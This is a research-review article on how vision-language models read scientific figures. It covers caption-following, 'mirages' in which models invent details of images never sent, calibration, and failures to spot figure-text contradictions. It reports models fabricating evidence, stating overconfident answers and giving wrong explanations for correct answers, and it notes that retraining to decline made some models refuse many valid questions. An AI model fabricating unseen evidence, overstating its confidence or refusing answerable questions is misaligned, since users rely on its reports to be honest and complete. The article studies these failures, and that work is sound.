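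GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the caption on 11% of these claims, Qwen3-VL-235B on 46% and Phi-4 on 95%. The first two resisted wrong values (94% and 95%) more often than wrong trends (84% and 80%). An 11% error rate is low for a summary but more worrying if the user is checking whether the caption is right.

Leaving the caption out does not clearly solve the problem, because GPT-5.2 and most of the other models described figures better with a partly false caption than with none. GPT-5.2 scored 91.3 with the caption and 89.6 without it. The true parts of the caption helped the models describe the figure more completely.

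Oamen and colleagues attribute caption-following to training that teaches models to trust the text they receive, rather than to a lack of ability. Their evidence is thin. They argue that Gemma resisted captions better than Phi-4 despite describing figures worse, but in their results Gemma described figures better, by 69.1 to 62.2. They also point out that Qwen3-VL-30B resisted captions less well than the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. However, the 30B model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters (its learned numerical settings) for each token. Across the three Qwen models, resistance rises steadily with the number of parameters used per token. The caption results are therefore compatible with the simpler explanation that models rely on text when they can't read the image well.

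### Answers about images that were never sent

To measure how often models produce mirages, Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, from X-rays and microscope slides to maps and circuit diagrams, and gave them to the models without any images. GPT-5 classified a reply as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Course notes from the University of Virginia list the rates for three of them: 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1.

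Some replies were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro supplied a Texas licence plate number and gave the size of a crowd as exactly 98 people. When the models were asked to identify an object in the sky, Gemini 3 Pro named Mars and mentioned a white polar cap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the Moon, and GPT-4.1 named Saturn.

Small changes in wording made mirages more common. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction in image tests, to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' mirage rates rose to 90–100%. The companies' chat apps produced fewer mirages than the programming interfaces that developers use, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" raised the apps' rates to a similar level. Anyone who processes figures in bulk faces a realistic risk of this, because a script could easily include such a line when the upload has failed.

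OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was more willing than earlier models to answer CharXiv questions about research charts after the company removed the charts. OpenAI traced part of the increase to prompts with strict formats, such as "Only output an integer". A researcher who wants values for a spreadsheet might well give the same instruction, which does not allow the answer "the image is missing".

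In a follow-up, *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 19,004 samples from ten fields, including blank and unrelated images, and found mirage rates of 57.3–75.0%. They also built a detector that uses CLIP, an older model trained to match images with text, to measure how well the image fits the question. Withholding answers when the fit was poor cut the mirage rate to 7.5%, and combining the detector with other checks cut it to 5.9–7.2%. This should help when someone uploads the wrong file, but it would probably do little about a blurred label or an imaginary benchmark line, because in those cases the image does fit the question.

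### How ordinary training permits mirages

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) argues that mirages result from how developers train these models, specifically the training loss and the training data.

In ordinary training, the model receives an image and a question and assigns a probability to the correct answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss.

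Call the answer A, the question Q and the image V. The lowest average loss that any model can reach is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains when both the question and the image are known. For a model that ignores the image, the lowest possible loss is H(A | Q), the uncertainty that remains when only the question is known. The difference between them is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

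which is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If the questions largely give away their answers, this difference is small, and a model that ignores images does nearly as well in training as one that reads them.

For example, suppose that the training questions ask whether cell survival falls as the dose of a drug rises, and that it does in 95 out of 100 plots. A model that reads every plot correctly has a loss of 0. A model that ignores the plots and always gives "yes" a probability of 95% has an average loss of 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 3.00, or about 0.20. If survival fell in only half of the plots, the lowest average loss a model could reach without using them would be 0.69. Learning to read the plots therefore reduces the loss less when the answers are more predictable.

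This part of the argument is mathematically sound but doesn't show that real models ignore images. A model still gets a lower loss by reading the image whenever the image adds information, and it often adds a lot. In the ten subject areas that Ahmed and colleagues used, having the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points. Models that can read the peak of a curve are using the image at least some of the time.

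The part about training data bears more directly on this behaviour. If every training example comes with the right image, training never penalises the model for answering confidently when the image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model then behaves as if it had the most likely image for the question. If asked for the lethal dose in a missing plot, it would give a typical dose. This could also explain Asadi and colleagues' finding that Gemini 3 Pro tended to report disease in nonexistent medical scans, because people mostly save and ask about images that show something noteworthy.

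The explanation of how a model fills the gap is an assumption, though, and cannot be proved. The claim that training data contain no unusable images is also too strong to apply to every model. The public dataset VizWiz includes questions that cannot be answered from its photographs, and AI companies reveal little about what else they train on.

### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. They first adjust the part of the model that passes visual information to the language model, so that the right image for a question scores higher than wrong ones. They then train the language model on each question four times: with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. The model should answer when given the right image and decline when given any of the other three.

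They applied this to ten open models in 15 training runs and tested the results on 1,000 new questions. When the image didn't support the question, the models answered as if it did in 45.0–88.2% of cases before training and 2.9–18.1% afterwards. The AI model that judged the replies counted more of them as mirages than human judges did, so the true rates are probably lower both before and after training.

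The averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B over four runs show where the method works and what it costs:

| Image shown | Error counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Answers anyway | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from another field | Answers anyway | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, from the same field | Answers anyway | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | Declines or fails to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Wrong images from the same field, such as Figure 3 uploaded in place of Figure 2, remain a problem, and they are the most likely mix-up for someone who works with research papers. The decline in performance on valid questions also varied greatly between runs. In one run with another model, InternVL3-8B, the mirage rate fell to 2.9%, but the model failed to answer 44.3% of the valid questions and its accuracy dropped from 52.9% to 35.9%.

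The best evidence for the role of training data comes from Ahmed and colleagues, who also retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different selections of examples. Training it only on questions with the right image raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. Adding examples with blank images eliminated mirages for blank images, but the model still answered 91.6% of the questions with a wrong image. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions about the right image left the overall rate at 77.3%. With all four kinds of example, the rate fell to 6.1%. The model seems to have learned to decline almost only in the particular situations it met in training. These results are direct evidence that training data affects the mirage rate, though for a single fairly small model.

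The evidence for the loss argument is weaker. When Ahmed and colleagues trained a model with the exact loss their proof covers, the mirage rate barely changed. Their first training stage, which uses a different version of that loss, raised the rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.0% to 72.6% when used alone. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from the examples of declining to answer.

Retraining also made no clear difference on HallusionBench, a test that uses paired questions to check whether a model's answers depend on the image. The score rose from 56.2% to 56.7%, a change within sampling error. A model that has learned to notice a missing figure may still invent details in the figures it receives.

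### Competing explanations

Poor vision explains much of the difference between strong and weak models. In the tests by Oamen and colleagues, models that described figures better also resisted misleading questions and captions better, with few exceptions. Ahmed and colleagues found that mirages became less common with size in the Qwen2.5-VL family, falling from 45.0% at 7 billion parameters to 28.1% at 72 billion. But poor vision can't explain an answer about an image that isn't there, and it probably doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 acknowledges so many fewer blurred labels than Gemini 3.1 Pro, since the two describe figures about equally well.

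Pressure to answer may better explain that difference. GPT-5.2 mentioned the blurred text in 23% of its open descriptions but only 8% of its replies to direct questions, so it apparently detected some blurs that it didn't mention when asked for an answer. Gemini and at least five of the other models acknowledged the blur more often when asked directly, so the results don't support a general tendency, although Oamen and colleagues treat it as one and attribute it to training models to be helpful. The comparison is also uneven, because a model can leave the label out of a description but not out of a direct answer.

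Experiments that change only the instructions give firmer evidence that instructions matter. When Ahmed and colleagues told the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly, its mirage rate doubled from 44.7% to 89.9%. Telling it to abstain when it lacked evidence cut the rate to 7.0%, but it then failed to answer 38.0% of valid questions. The effect of instructions also depends on what the model has already learned to do. After both stages of retraining, the instruction to answer directly raised the rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%.

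Reliance on captions explains errors that repeat a false caption, but it doesn't explain mirages, because the questions that produced them came without captions. The wording of the question may have a similar effect. A model that relies more on text than on the image could repeat a benchmark line from a user's question as readily as a false trend from a caption, and the models most prone to one of these errors were generally prone to the other.

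A model that invents its evidence can still answer correctly from remembered knowledge. In one case from *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025), GPT-5 mini received a blank image in place of a heart tracing. It described a slow heartbeat and other details of the missing trace, and still reached the correct diagnosis. Clues in the question can be enough to get the answer right. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on new questions. Models also used prior knowledge to answer many of the materials science textbook problems described earlier.

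Asadi and colleagues started with a test about microscope images and removed every question that any of three models answered correctly without the image. With the images restored, GPT-5.1 answered 15.4% of the remaining questions correctly, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. Some drop was inevitable, because the filtering also removed questions the models had guessed correctly by luck. But a score below chance suggests that the model often gave the same wrong answer it would have given from the text alone.

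General knowledge of what such charts tend to contain explains the models' answers about the blurred labels much better than memory of particular figures does. The charts came from preprints published between 2023 and 2025, many of which could have been in the training data, yet at least 86% of the models' specific answers were wrong. General knowledge would produce plausible but wrong labels like the one GPT-5.2 gave.

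Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, suggest that mirages have two causes. The model may answer from clues in the text, or it may form an internal representation of an image that doesn't exist. They looked for traces of this in the internal activity of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. On radiology questions, a simple classifier could tell mirage-like replies from others 75% and 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the researchers had to infer which replies were mirage-like. They labelled a reply that way if it closely matched the model's reply to the same question without the image, which can also happen when the model reads the image properly and finds what it would have guessed. They leave the question of cause to later work.

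Oamen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't separate pressure to answer from limits of vision, or show whether a failure begins in the vision encoder or the language model. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differ in both parts, and probably in how they resize images and in their training data, so comparing their scores can't show which difference matters. Retraining one model with a single change at a time could, but only OpenAI and Google can retrain these two. An easier experiment would be to crop and enlarge the blurred labels and ask GPT-5.2 only whether they are legible. If it usually answered no, its vision would be good enough, and the fault would lie in how it responds to a question it can't answer.

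## Do a model's confidence and explanations show when it is right?

A model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether its answer is right. A model that guesses when it can't read a label would still be useful if it reported low confidence in every guess, because users would know which answers to check, but models do this only partly. Asking again can produce the same mistake, and even a correct answer can come with an explanation that misdescribes the figure.

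### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers ask a model many questions with known answers and have it state its confidence in each reply. They sort the replies into bins by stated confidence, such as 80–90%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that were right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), a study of models that read images, uses ten bins and this formula:

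ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers.

Suppose a model reads 100 doses from curves like those in the invented panel A and only ever states one of three levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 15 points | 0.075 |
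| 80% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 10 points | 0.030 |
| 60% | 20 | 11 (55%) | 5 points | 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.115, so the model's confidence is off by 11.5 percentage points on average. The model is overconfident at every level, but the ECE does not show this because it ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) relies mainly on plots of accuracy against confidence for this reason, and because less accurate models tend to have a larger ECE even when their pattern of confidence is much the same.

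A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the model in the example had given a confidence of 72%, its overall accuracy, for all 100 doses, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would no longer show which readouts to check first.

### Stated confidence

Without special training, multimodal models can be badly calibrated. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.421 for Qwen3-VL models across thirteen benchmarks, so their confidence differed from their accuracy by about 42 percentage points on average. Further training cut the ECE to 0.098. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), which covers questions about medical images, describes stated confidence as the most practical kind to collect because it requires no access to the model's internals. However, it also describes stated confidence as poorly calibrated until developers train the model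 for it. People using a commercial chat app can't do that training themselves.

The lower ECE may not mean the trained model has learned to notice when it can't see something. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), researchers altered parts of the image description and reasoning that Qwen3-VL-8B had written before its answer. The model's confidence in what it had seen barely changed in about 64–73% of cases, and in 70–79% after VL-Calibration training. One possible explanation is that the training teaches a model how hard each type of question usually is, which would improve its average calibration without helping it recognise a particular misreading.

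More capable models aren't necessarily better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading language models using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes are penalised heavily. An answer given with 95% confidence scores 0.0025 if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing.

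*Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for four multimodal models. The models often stated 100% confidence, and their stated confidence could differ sharply from the probabilities they assigned to the words of their answers. Rewording the request didn't solve the problem, and asking for a confidence interval made the results worse overall.

### Declining to answer

A model can also signal uncertainty by declining to answer. If it usually declines questions it would get wrong, the fact that it answered is evidence that the answer is right.

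Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this for factual knowledge, in areas such as law, health and software engineering. It does not test figure reading. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced the original version with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The test's "hallucination rate" is better described as a guessing rate:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions declined)

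Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a guessing rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates leave out every question that the model answered correctly, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of all questions right. Its 11% guessing rate applies to the other 42%, so it got about 5% of all questions wrong, and about 93% of the answers it gave were right. Claude Opus 5.5's net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 48. Together with its guessing rate, that implies about 65% right and 17% wrong, so about 79% of its answers were right. Opus 5.5 answered more questions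 correctly than Carbon, but each answer it gave was less likely to be right.

Guessing matters less when a model usually has the answer. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score of 67 implies that it answered 12% incorrectly. It therefore guessed on more than half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, but about 87% of the answers it gave were right.

The rate can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the previous version of the test. It also varies with the effort setting, and Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% on high and 4% on medium.

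It is unknown whether these differences carry over to figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged unreadable chart labels far more often than GPT-5.2 did, which fits the pattern. But both are older models, and failing to flag a blurred label is a different failure from failing to flag a gap in knowledge.

### Agreement across repeated runs

Users can also check any model for uncertainty by asking it the same question several times and seeing how often the answers agree. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) compared this method with asking the model to rate its own answer. For the self-rating, they showed the model its answer, asked whether it was correct, and recorded how much more probable "yes" was than "no". To measure agreement, they ran each question ten times and calculated the share of runs that gave the most common answer.

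They then measured how well each signal ranked right answers above wrong ones. A score of 0 means the ranking was no better than random, and 1 means that discarding answers from the lowest-ranked up would remove every error before any correct answer. The table shows the results for two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, one that answers directly and one trained to reason first.

| Task | Direct: self-rating | Direct: agreement | Reasoning: self-rating | Reasoning: agreement |
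|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming pet breeds | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| General knowledge about photos | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Expert questions with images | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Visual mathematics | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.77 |

For the reasoning version, agreement was much the better signal on every task except pet breeds, which involve almost no reasoning; there were four tasks in all. Welch and colleagues describe agreement as reliable across all their datasets, but a score of 0.22 seems inconsistent with that. A likely explanation is that reasoning errors vary from run to run, while errors in perceiving an image tend to recur. Reading a figure requires both reasoning and perception, so agreement should be better at catching a calculation error than a misread curve.

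Developers sometimes use a third signal, the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. On visual mathematics, this signal scored 0.43 for the direct version and 0.01 for the reasoning version, even though accuracy rose from 63.6% to 80.3%. A reasoning model has usually written its answer in its reasoning before stating it, so the words become highly predictable whether or not they are right. In one case, a model's confidence in an answer of 3 inches rose steadily as it reasoned, although the correct answer was 2 inches.

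Welch and colleagues tested this explanation by blanking out the answer wherever it appeared in the reasoning. On the general-knowledge questions, the score for answer probability rose from 0.14 to 0.48. Blanking out the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21. A model that can see its previous answer is likely to be influenced by it in the same way, which is a good reason to start a new chat for each repeat.

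A model can give the same wrong answer about a chart however many times it is asked. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B 900 questions about computer-drawn charts and redrew each chart in eight other styles without changing the data. On 97 of the questions, the model was wrong even though its answers largely agreed across the different versions. Asking about the same chart eight times, which was tested on 39 of these stable errors, caught only 23% of them at a setting that wrongly flagged 14% of correct answers. Agreement did better when all the errors were included, with a right answer having higher agreement than a wrong one about 70% of the time.

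Khanbayov and Kurban instead propose changing the data and checking whether the model's answer changes by the right amount. Suppose a model reads a 40-unit bar as 48. It might be reading everything 20% too high, or adding 8 to everything. Doubling the bar and adding 40 units to it both bring it to 80, but a consistent answer would be 96 after doubling (twice 48) and 88 after adding (48 plus 40). A model that reads 20% too high would answer 96 both times, so only adding would reveal its error. A model that adds 8 would answer 88 both times, so only doubling would reveal its error. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that the two changes together expose every error that consists of multiplying by a constant, adding a constant, or both.

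Multiplying the data exposed 57 of the 64 stable errors it was tried on, and adding to the data exposed 48 of 64. Swapping two labels exposed only 2 of 31, because a model that always confuses A with B still confuses them after the swap. Overall, the method caught 54% of the stable errors at the same 14% rate of false alarms.

One limitation of the method is that anyone with the data to redraw a chart can also work out the right answer. For real charts, Khanbayov and Kurban had another model extract the data first, then doubled the values and redrew the charts. GPT-4o's answers failed to change as they should in 47.5% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 22.0%.

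Developers also can't make a model more accurate just by training it to agree with itself. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026), a companion paper, found that training a model on its own most common answers made it agree with itself more often but reduced its knowledge.

### Correct answers with wrong explanations

An explanation gives users more to check than a confidence score does, because they can compare each fact in it with the figure. *CrossPanel* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) made this comparison systematically. Its test has 2,650 multiple-choice questions about multi-panel figures from eight disciplines, mostly biology, medicine, materials science and chemistry. In 2,155 of them, the model has to use one finding to decide where to look next. For example, one question requires picking out a study arm by its sensory results at six months, then reading that arm's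 median motor result at twelve months. The other 495 questions require combining observations that the model can look up separately.

Lu and colleagues audited the explanations that 15 models gave for 251 of these questions, 3,765 responses in all. They checked four facts in each:

- **Object:** whether the model picked the right thing, here the right arm of the study.
- **Condition:** whether it used the right circumstances and rule of comparison, such as twelve months and the median.
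- **Link between panels:** whether it followed its chosen object to the matching data in the other panel.
- **Readout:** whether it read or calculated the value there correctly.

They judged the link and the readout for whichever object the model chose. A model that chose the wrong arm but read that arm's median correctly therefore lost credit only for its choice of object.

A response passed the joint score only if the answer was correct and the explanation got all four facts right. A response that left out a necessary fact failed, but the omission did not count as an explicit error. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the best of the 15 models, answered 190 of the 251 questions correctly. Of those 190 responses, 16 contained an explicit error and 8 more lacked complete support, so 166 passed.

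Across all the models, between 8.4% and 56.6% of correct answers came with an explicit factual error. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Answer correct | Answer and all four facts correct | Correct answers with an explicit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 75.7% | 66.1% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72.1% | 57.4% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.3% | 62.5% | 10.6% |
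| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 68.9% | 57.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 37.5% | 24.8% |
| Molmo2-8B | 45.0% | 14.3% | 56.6% |

A model could choose the correct answer and still misread the figure substantially. In one question, InternVL3.5-38B reported a change of about −10 percentage points where the figure shows −6. In another, Qwen3.5-4B chose the correct type of immune cell but confused the control samples' markers with those of the treated samples.

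Lu and colleagues emphasise that the joint score changes the ranking, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats GPT-5.4 mini on answers alone but loses when the facts are scored too. But DeepSeek led by only two questions out of 251, and on the full set of 2,650 GPT-5.4 mini was already ahead, by 67.6% to 63.9%. Better evidence that the audit adds something is that GPT-5.4 mini had 13 more fully supported answers than DeepSeek, despite having two fewer correct ones.

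The 15 models were mostly small or inexpensive, and the version of GPT-4o was from 2024. Explicit errors were generally less common in the more accurate models, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better than 8.4%, but how much better is unknown. GPT-6 Astra only graded the responses, comparing them with reference records that people had reviewed. Any grading mistakes would affect all of these percentages.

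The multiple-choice format probably accounts for part of the gap. With four options, a model that misreads the figure can still pick the right one by luck or from clues in the text. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B got 34.5% right with no image. Its accuracy stayed at about 67% whichever order the options came in, but it changed its answer on 82 of 247 questions when the order changed, so some of its correct answers depended on the order. Researchers usually ask open questions about a figure, with no options to choose from, so a misread value leads to a wrong answer.

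Asking for an explanation may still improve the answer. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 67.6% when asked for a brief explanation and 48.2% when asked for the answer alone. When Lu and colleagues instead had the model set out its response in four fields, it scored only 50.6%.

### Telling the model where to look

The audit distinguishes between looking at the wrong thing and misreading the right thing, which need different remedies. Lu and colleagues tested remedies on 57 questions by giving the models either a general reminder or a verified hint that named the correct object and condition but not the value. They also tried adding enlarged sections of the figure.

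Qwen3.5-35B-A3B could often read the correct value when told where to look. With the hint, it found and read the value correctly for 42 of 57 questions, up from 29, a gain of 22.8 percentage points. The estimate is rough because the sample is small (95% interval 10.5 to 36.8 points). Enlarged sections alone raised the count only to 30, and combining them with the hint gave 39, slightly fewer than the hint alone.

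The smaller Qwen3.5-4B needed both the hint and the enlarged sections. On the question about the study arms, with the hint alone, it chose the right arm but read the median as about zero. With the enlarged sections alone, it chose the wrong arm. With both, it chose the right arm and read the median as about 0.5.

Researchers who know the figure can supply similar hints by naming the group, condition and panel in the question. People had verified every hint in the experiment, so the gain depends on those details being right. Someone who is unsure which line represents the mutant cells in panel A would do better to ask the model to identify it and then check the answer against the legend.

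### How much confidence and explanations are worth

A sign of confidence is useful only to the extent that it is more common among right answers than wrong ones. In the worked example of calibration, 72% of all doses were correct, compared with 80% of those the model gave with 95% confidence. A user who sees "95%" should therefore raise their own confidence from 72% to 80%. The user can't make that adjustment without a record of the model's accuracy on similar figures.

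Agreement between runs can be even weaker evidence when the errors are stable. In Khanbayov and Kurban's test, 86% of correct answers passed the check of repeated runs, but so did 77% of the stable errors. Suppose a model reads 80% of the values on a type of chart correctly and all its errors are stable. Passing this check would raise the probability that a given readout is right from 80% to only 82%. Passing the test of changed data would raise it to 88%, because only 46% of the stable errors got through. Many real errors are less stable, so agreement will usually be stronger evidence than this, but a user can't tell from the agreement itself which kind of error is present. Disagreement is more informative, because if a model reads two clearly different doses from the same curve, at least one must be wrong.

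An explanation is most useful when it is specific enough to check. "Mutant cells tolerate more of the drug" gives a reader little to check against panel A. "The dashed line, for mutant cells, crosses 50% survival at 32 micromolar" gives a line, a group, a threshold and a dose, and the reader can compare each with the figure in under a minute. Until someone does, these details are weak evidence that the model is right, even if the explanation is fluent and persuasive. In Lu and colleagues' audit, every model made more explicit errors in the readout than in any of the other three facts, so a reader with little time should check the dose first.

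## Can models find figures that contradict the text?

Peer reviewers usually have to decide for themselves which figures to check. If one caption in a paper misdescribes a diagram, they have to notice it among perhaps a dozen figures and tables. The multimodal models tested so far rarely manage this on their own. They do better when someone names the figure, but still miss most contradictions.

### Contradictions that peer reviewers noticed

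Testing this requires papers with known contradictions, preferably real ones. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) takes them from public peer reviews of papers submitted in 2024 and 2025 to ICLR, a machine learning conference. It uses only rejected or withdrawn papers whose authors had not replied to the reviewers, because authors who reply usually correct the problem. A language model picked out 6,056 possible inconsistencies from 18,009 reviews. Annotators then checked these against the papers and kept 384, from 353 papers. Of these, 23.7% were conflicts within a single figure and 21.9% were conflicts between a figure and the text. The rest involved other combinations of text, figures, tables and equations.

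Selch and colleagues turned the inconsistencies into multiple-choice questions with four options. In one task, the model has to identify the inconsistency, and in another it has to choose how to fix it. In a third, which uses 192 questions about pairs of visual elements, it has to choose the element that conflicts with the one shown. The questions in all three tasks reveal to the model that something is wrong.

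GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had the best average of 21 models, at 53.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 52.8%. On the first task, accuracy fell as the models received more of the paper:

| Model | Relevant parts only | Whole page | Whole paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 63.8% | 58.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 54.7% | 39.8% |
| GPT-5 (minimal effort) | 53.6% | 47.1% | 40.9% |
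| GLM 4.5V | 51.8% | 45.8% | 40.9% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Some of that fall may come from lost image detail rather than the difficulty of searching a whole paper. To fit the paper into five images, the researchers arranged its pages in collages three columns wide, which many models probably shrank, blurring the figures.

The wording of the answer options can also reveal the correct one. With options in ordinary language, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right inconsistency 57.6% of the time without seeing any of the paper. Selch and colleagues rewrote the options as uniform structured records, which cut that score to 34.0%, and used this format for the results in the table.

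In a small comparison, eight experienced computer science researchers answered 77.5% of questions correctly when given the relevant parts of a paper and 65.0% when given the whole paper, with 40 answers in each condition. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81.6% and 83.8% with the same ordinary-language answer options. But it also scored 70.1% without the paper, compared with 27.5% for the researchers, so its higher scores are poor evidence that it checks papers better than they do. A model that does use the figure can also misread it and still choose the right option, as Lu and colleagues found in their audit of explanations.

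### Reviewing 31 papers without a hint

In November 2026, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues removed both the options and the warning in *When Figures Disagree with Text*. They chose 31 papers from PRISMM-Bench, each with a contradiction that a peer reviewer had noticed, and had six models review them from images of every page. The prompt asked for a thorough, critical review and told the models not to assume that the paper contained an error.

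One of the papers has a diagram of three setups on its fifth page. The caption says the third setup takes text as input, but the diagram shows a photograph going into it. The paper doesn't mention the conflict, so a reviewer can find it only by comparing the diagram with the caption.

Each model reviewed each paper up to eight times. Half of the reviews used unmodified pages, and the other half used pages with a border drawn around either the flawed figure or an unrelated one. The 1,445 completed reviews ended as follows:

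| What the review did | Share of reviews |
|---|---|
| Did not mention the flawed figure | 39.4% |
| Mentioned it without raising a concern | 34.2% |
| Raised a concern, but not an accepted diagnosis | 23.2% |
| Diagnosed the contradiction, according to two AI graders | 3.3% |

Reviews mentioned the flawed figure 60.6% of the time, but only 47 reviews (3.3%) counted as diagnosing what was wrong with it. Drawing a border around the flawed figure instead of an unrelated one made no clear difference. It raised the diagnosis rate by 1.1 percentage points, less than the variation between repeated reviews of identical pages.

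A review's mention of a flawed figure is weak evidence that the model noticed the flaw. For 25 of the papers, Zhang and colleagues compared the flawed figure or table with the nearest one of the same kind that had no known flaw. Reviews mentioned the flawed one 57.9% of the time and its neighbour 53.6% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Among 276 reviews that raised a concern without diagnosing the flaw, only 30.4% alleged a conflict between two parts of the paper. The others made some other criticism of the figure.

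Repeating the review would not have helped with most papers, since 17 of the 31 went through a combined 795 reviews without an accepted diagnosis. Three papers accounted for 23 of the 47 accepted diagnoses. The diagnosis rate was 4.9% for literal mismatches, such as a wrong label, and 2.0% for contradictions that depended more on interpretation.

Even 3.3% is probably too high. Two of the researchers read 100 of the reviews without knowing which model had written them or how the AI graders had marked them. The sample included 20 accepted diagnoses, of which 19 were clear enough to judge, and both researchers confirmed only 10 of those 19. If that share held for all 47 accepted diagnoses, the true rate would be about 1.7%, but with so few cases the share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The graders seem to have wrongly rejected few reviews, since none of those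 they rejected was confirmed by both researchers.

One paper accounts for 10 of the 47 accepted diagnoses, more than any other, but it may not contain a real contradiction. One of its tables counts how often a search method selected each set of inputs, and one of its figures shows how well a system performed after training with each set. The two rankings differ, but the set selected most often need not perform best. Without that paper, the rate of accepted diagnoses is 2.65%. Peer reviewers' complaints are an imperfect standard for judging models' answers, though a more realistic one than a list of errors invented for a test.

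### What happens when someone names the figure

A second run on the same papers tested which kinds of help make a difference. In one version of the request, the researchers named the flawed figure without saying that anything was wrong with it. In another, they told the model to check the paper for contradictions. A third did both. Each version produced 186 reviews, one from each of the six models for each of the 31 papers.

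| Request | Raised a concern about the figure | Accepted diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Review the paper | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| Review it and check for contradictions | 23.1% | 7.0% |
| Review it, with the figure named | 82.3% | 20.4% |
| Both | 88.7% | 17.2% |

Naming the figure raised the diagnosis rate by 16.1 points (95% interval 9.1 to 24.2). The instruction to check for contradictions raised it by 2.7 points when used alone and lowered it by 3.2 points when the figure was already named, but both changes could be due to chance. The instruction may still help a little, but these results make it unlikely that it helps as much as naming the figure.

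These rates come from the same kind of AI grading as before, and nobody checked this run by hand. Even if the rates are too high, naming the figure still multiplied the diagnosis rate by almost five, provided the graders were equally lenient with every request.

Roughly four out of five reviews missed the contradiction even when the figure was named. Of the failed attempts that graders examined in detail, 41.8% concerned the right element but described the wrong problem when the figure was named, compared with 9.8% when it was not. For example, a model might criticise the faulty arrow in a diagram for lacking a label, when the real problem was that it led to the wrong box.

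Giving a model the conflicting text did not solve the problem. For 14 papers where this was possible, the researchers supplied a crop of the flawed element and the clause it contradicted. The diagnosis rate was 15.5%, compared with 22.6% for the same papers when they only named the figure. Fourteen papers are too few to show that the extra material made diagnosis worse. Most of the failed attempts that graders examined were about something other than the flaw.

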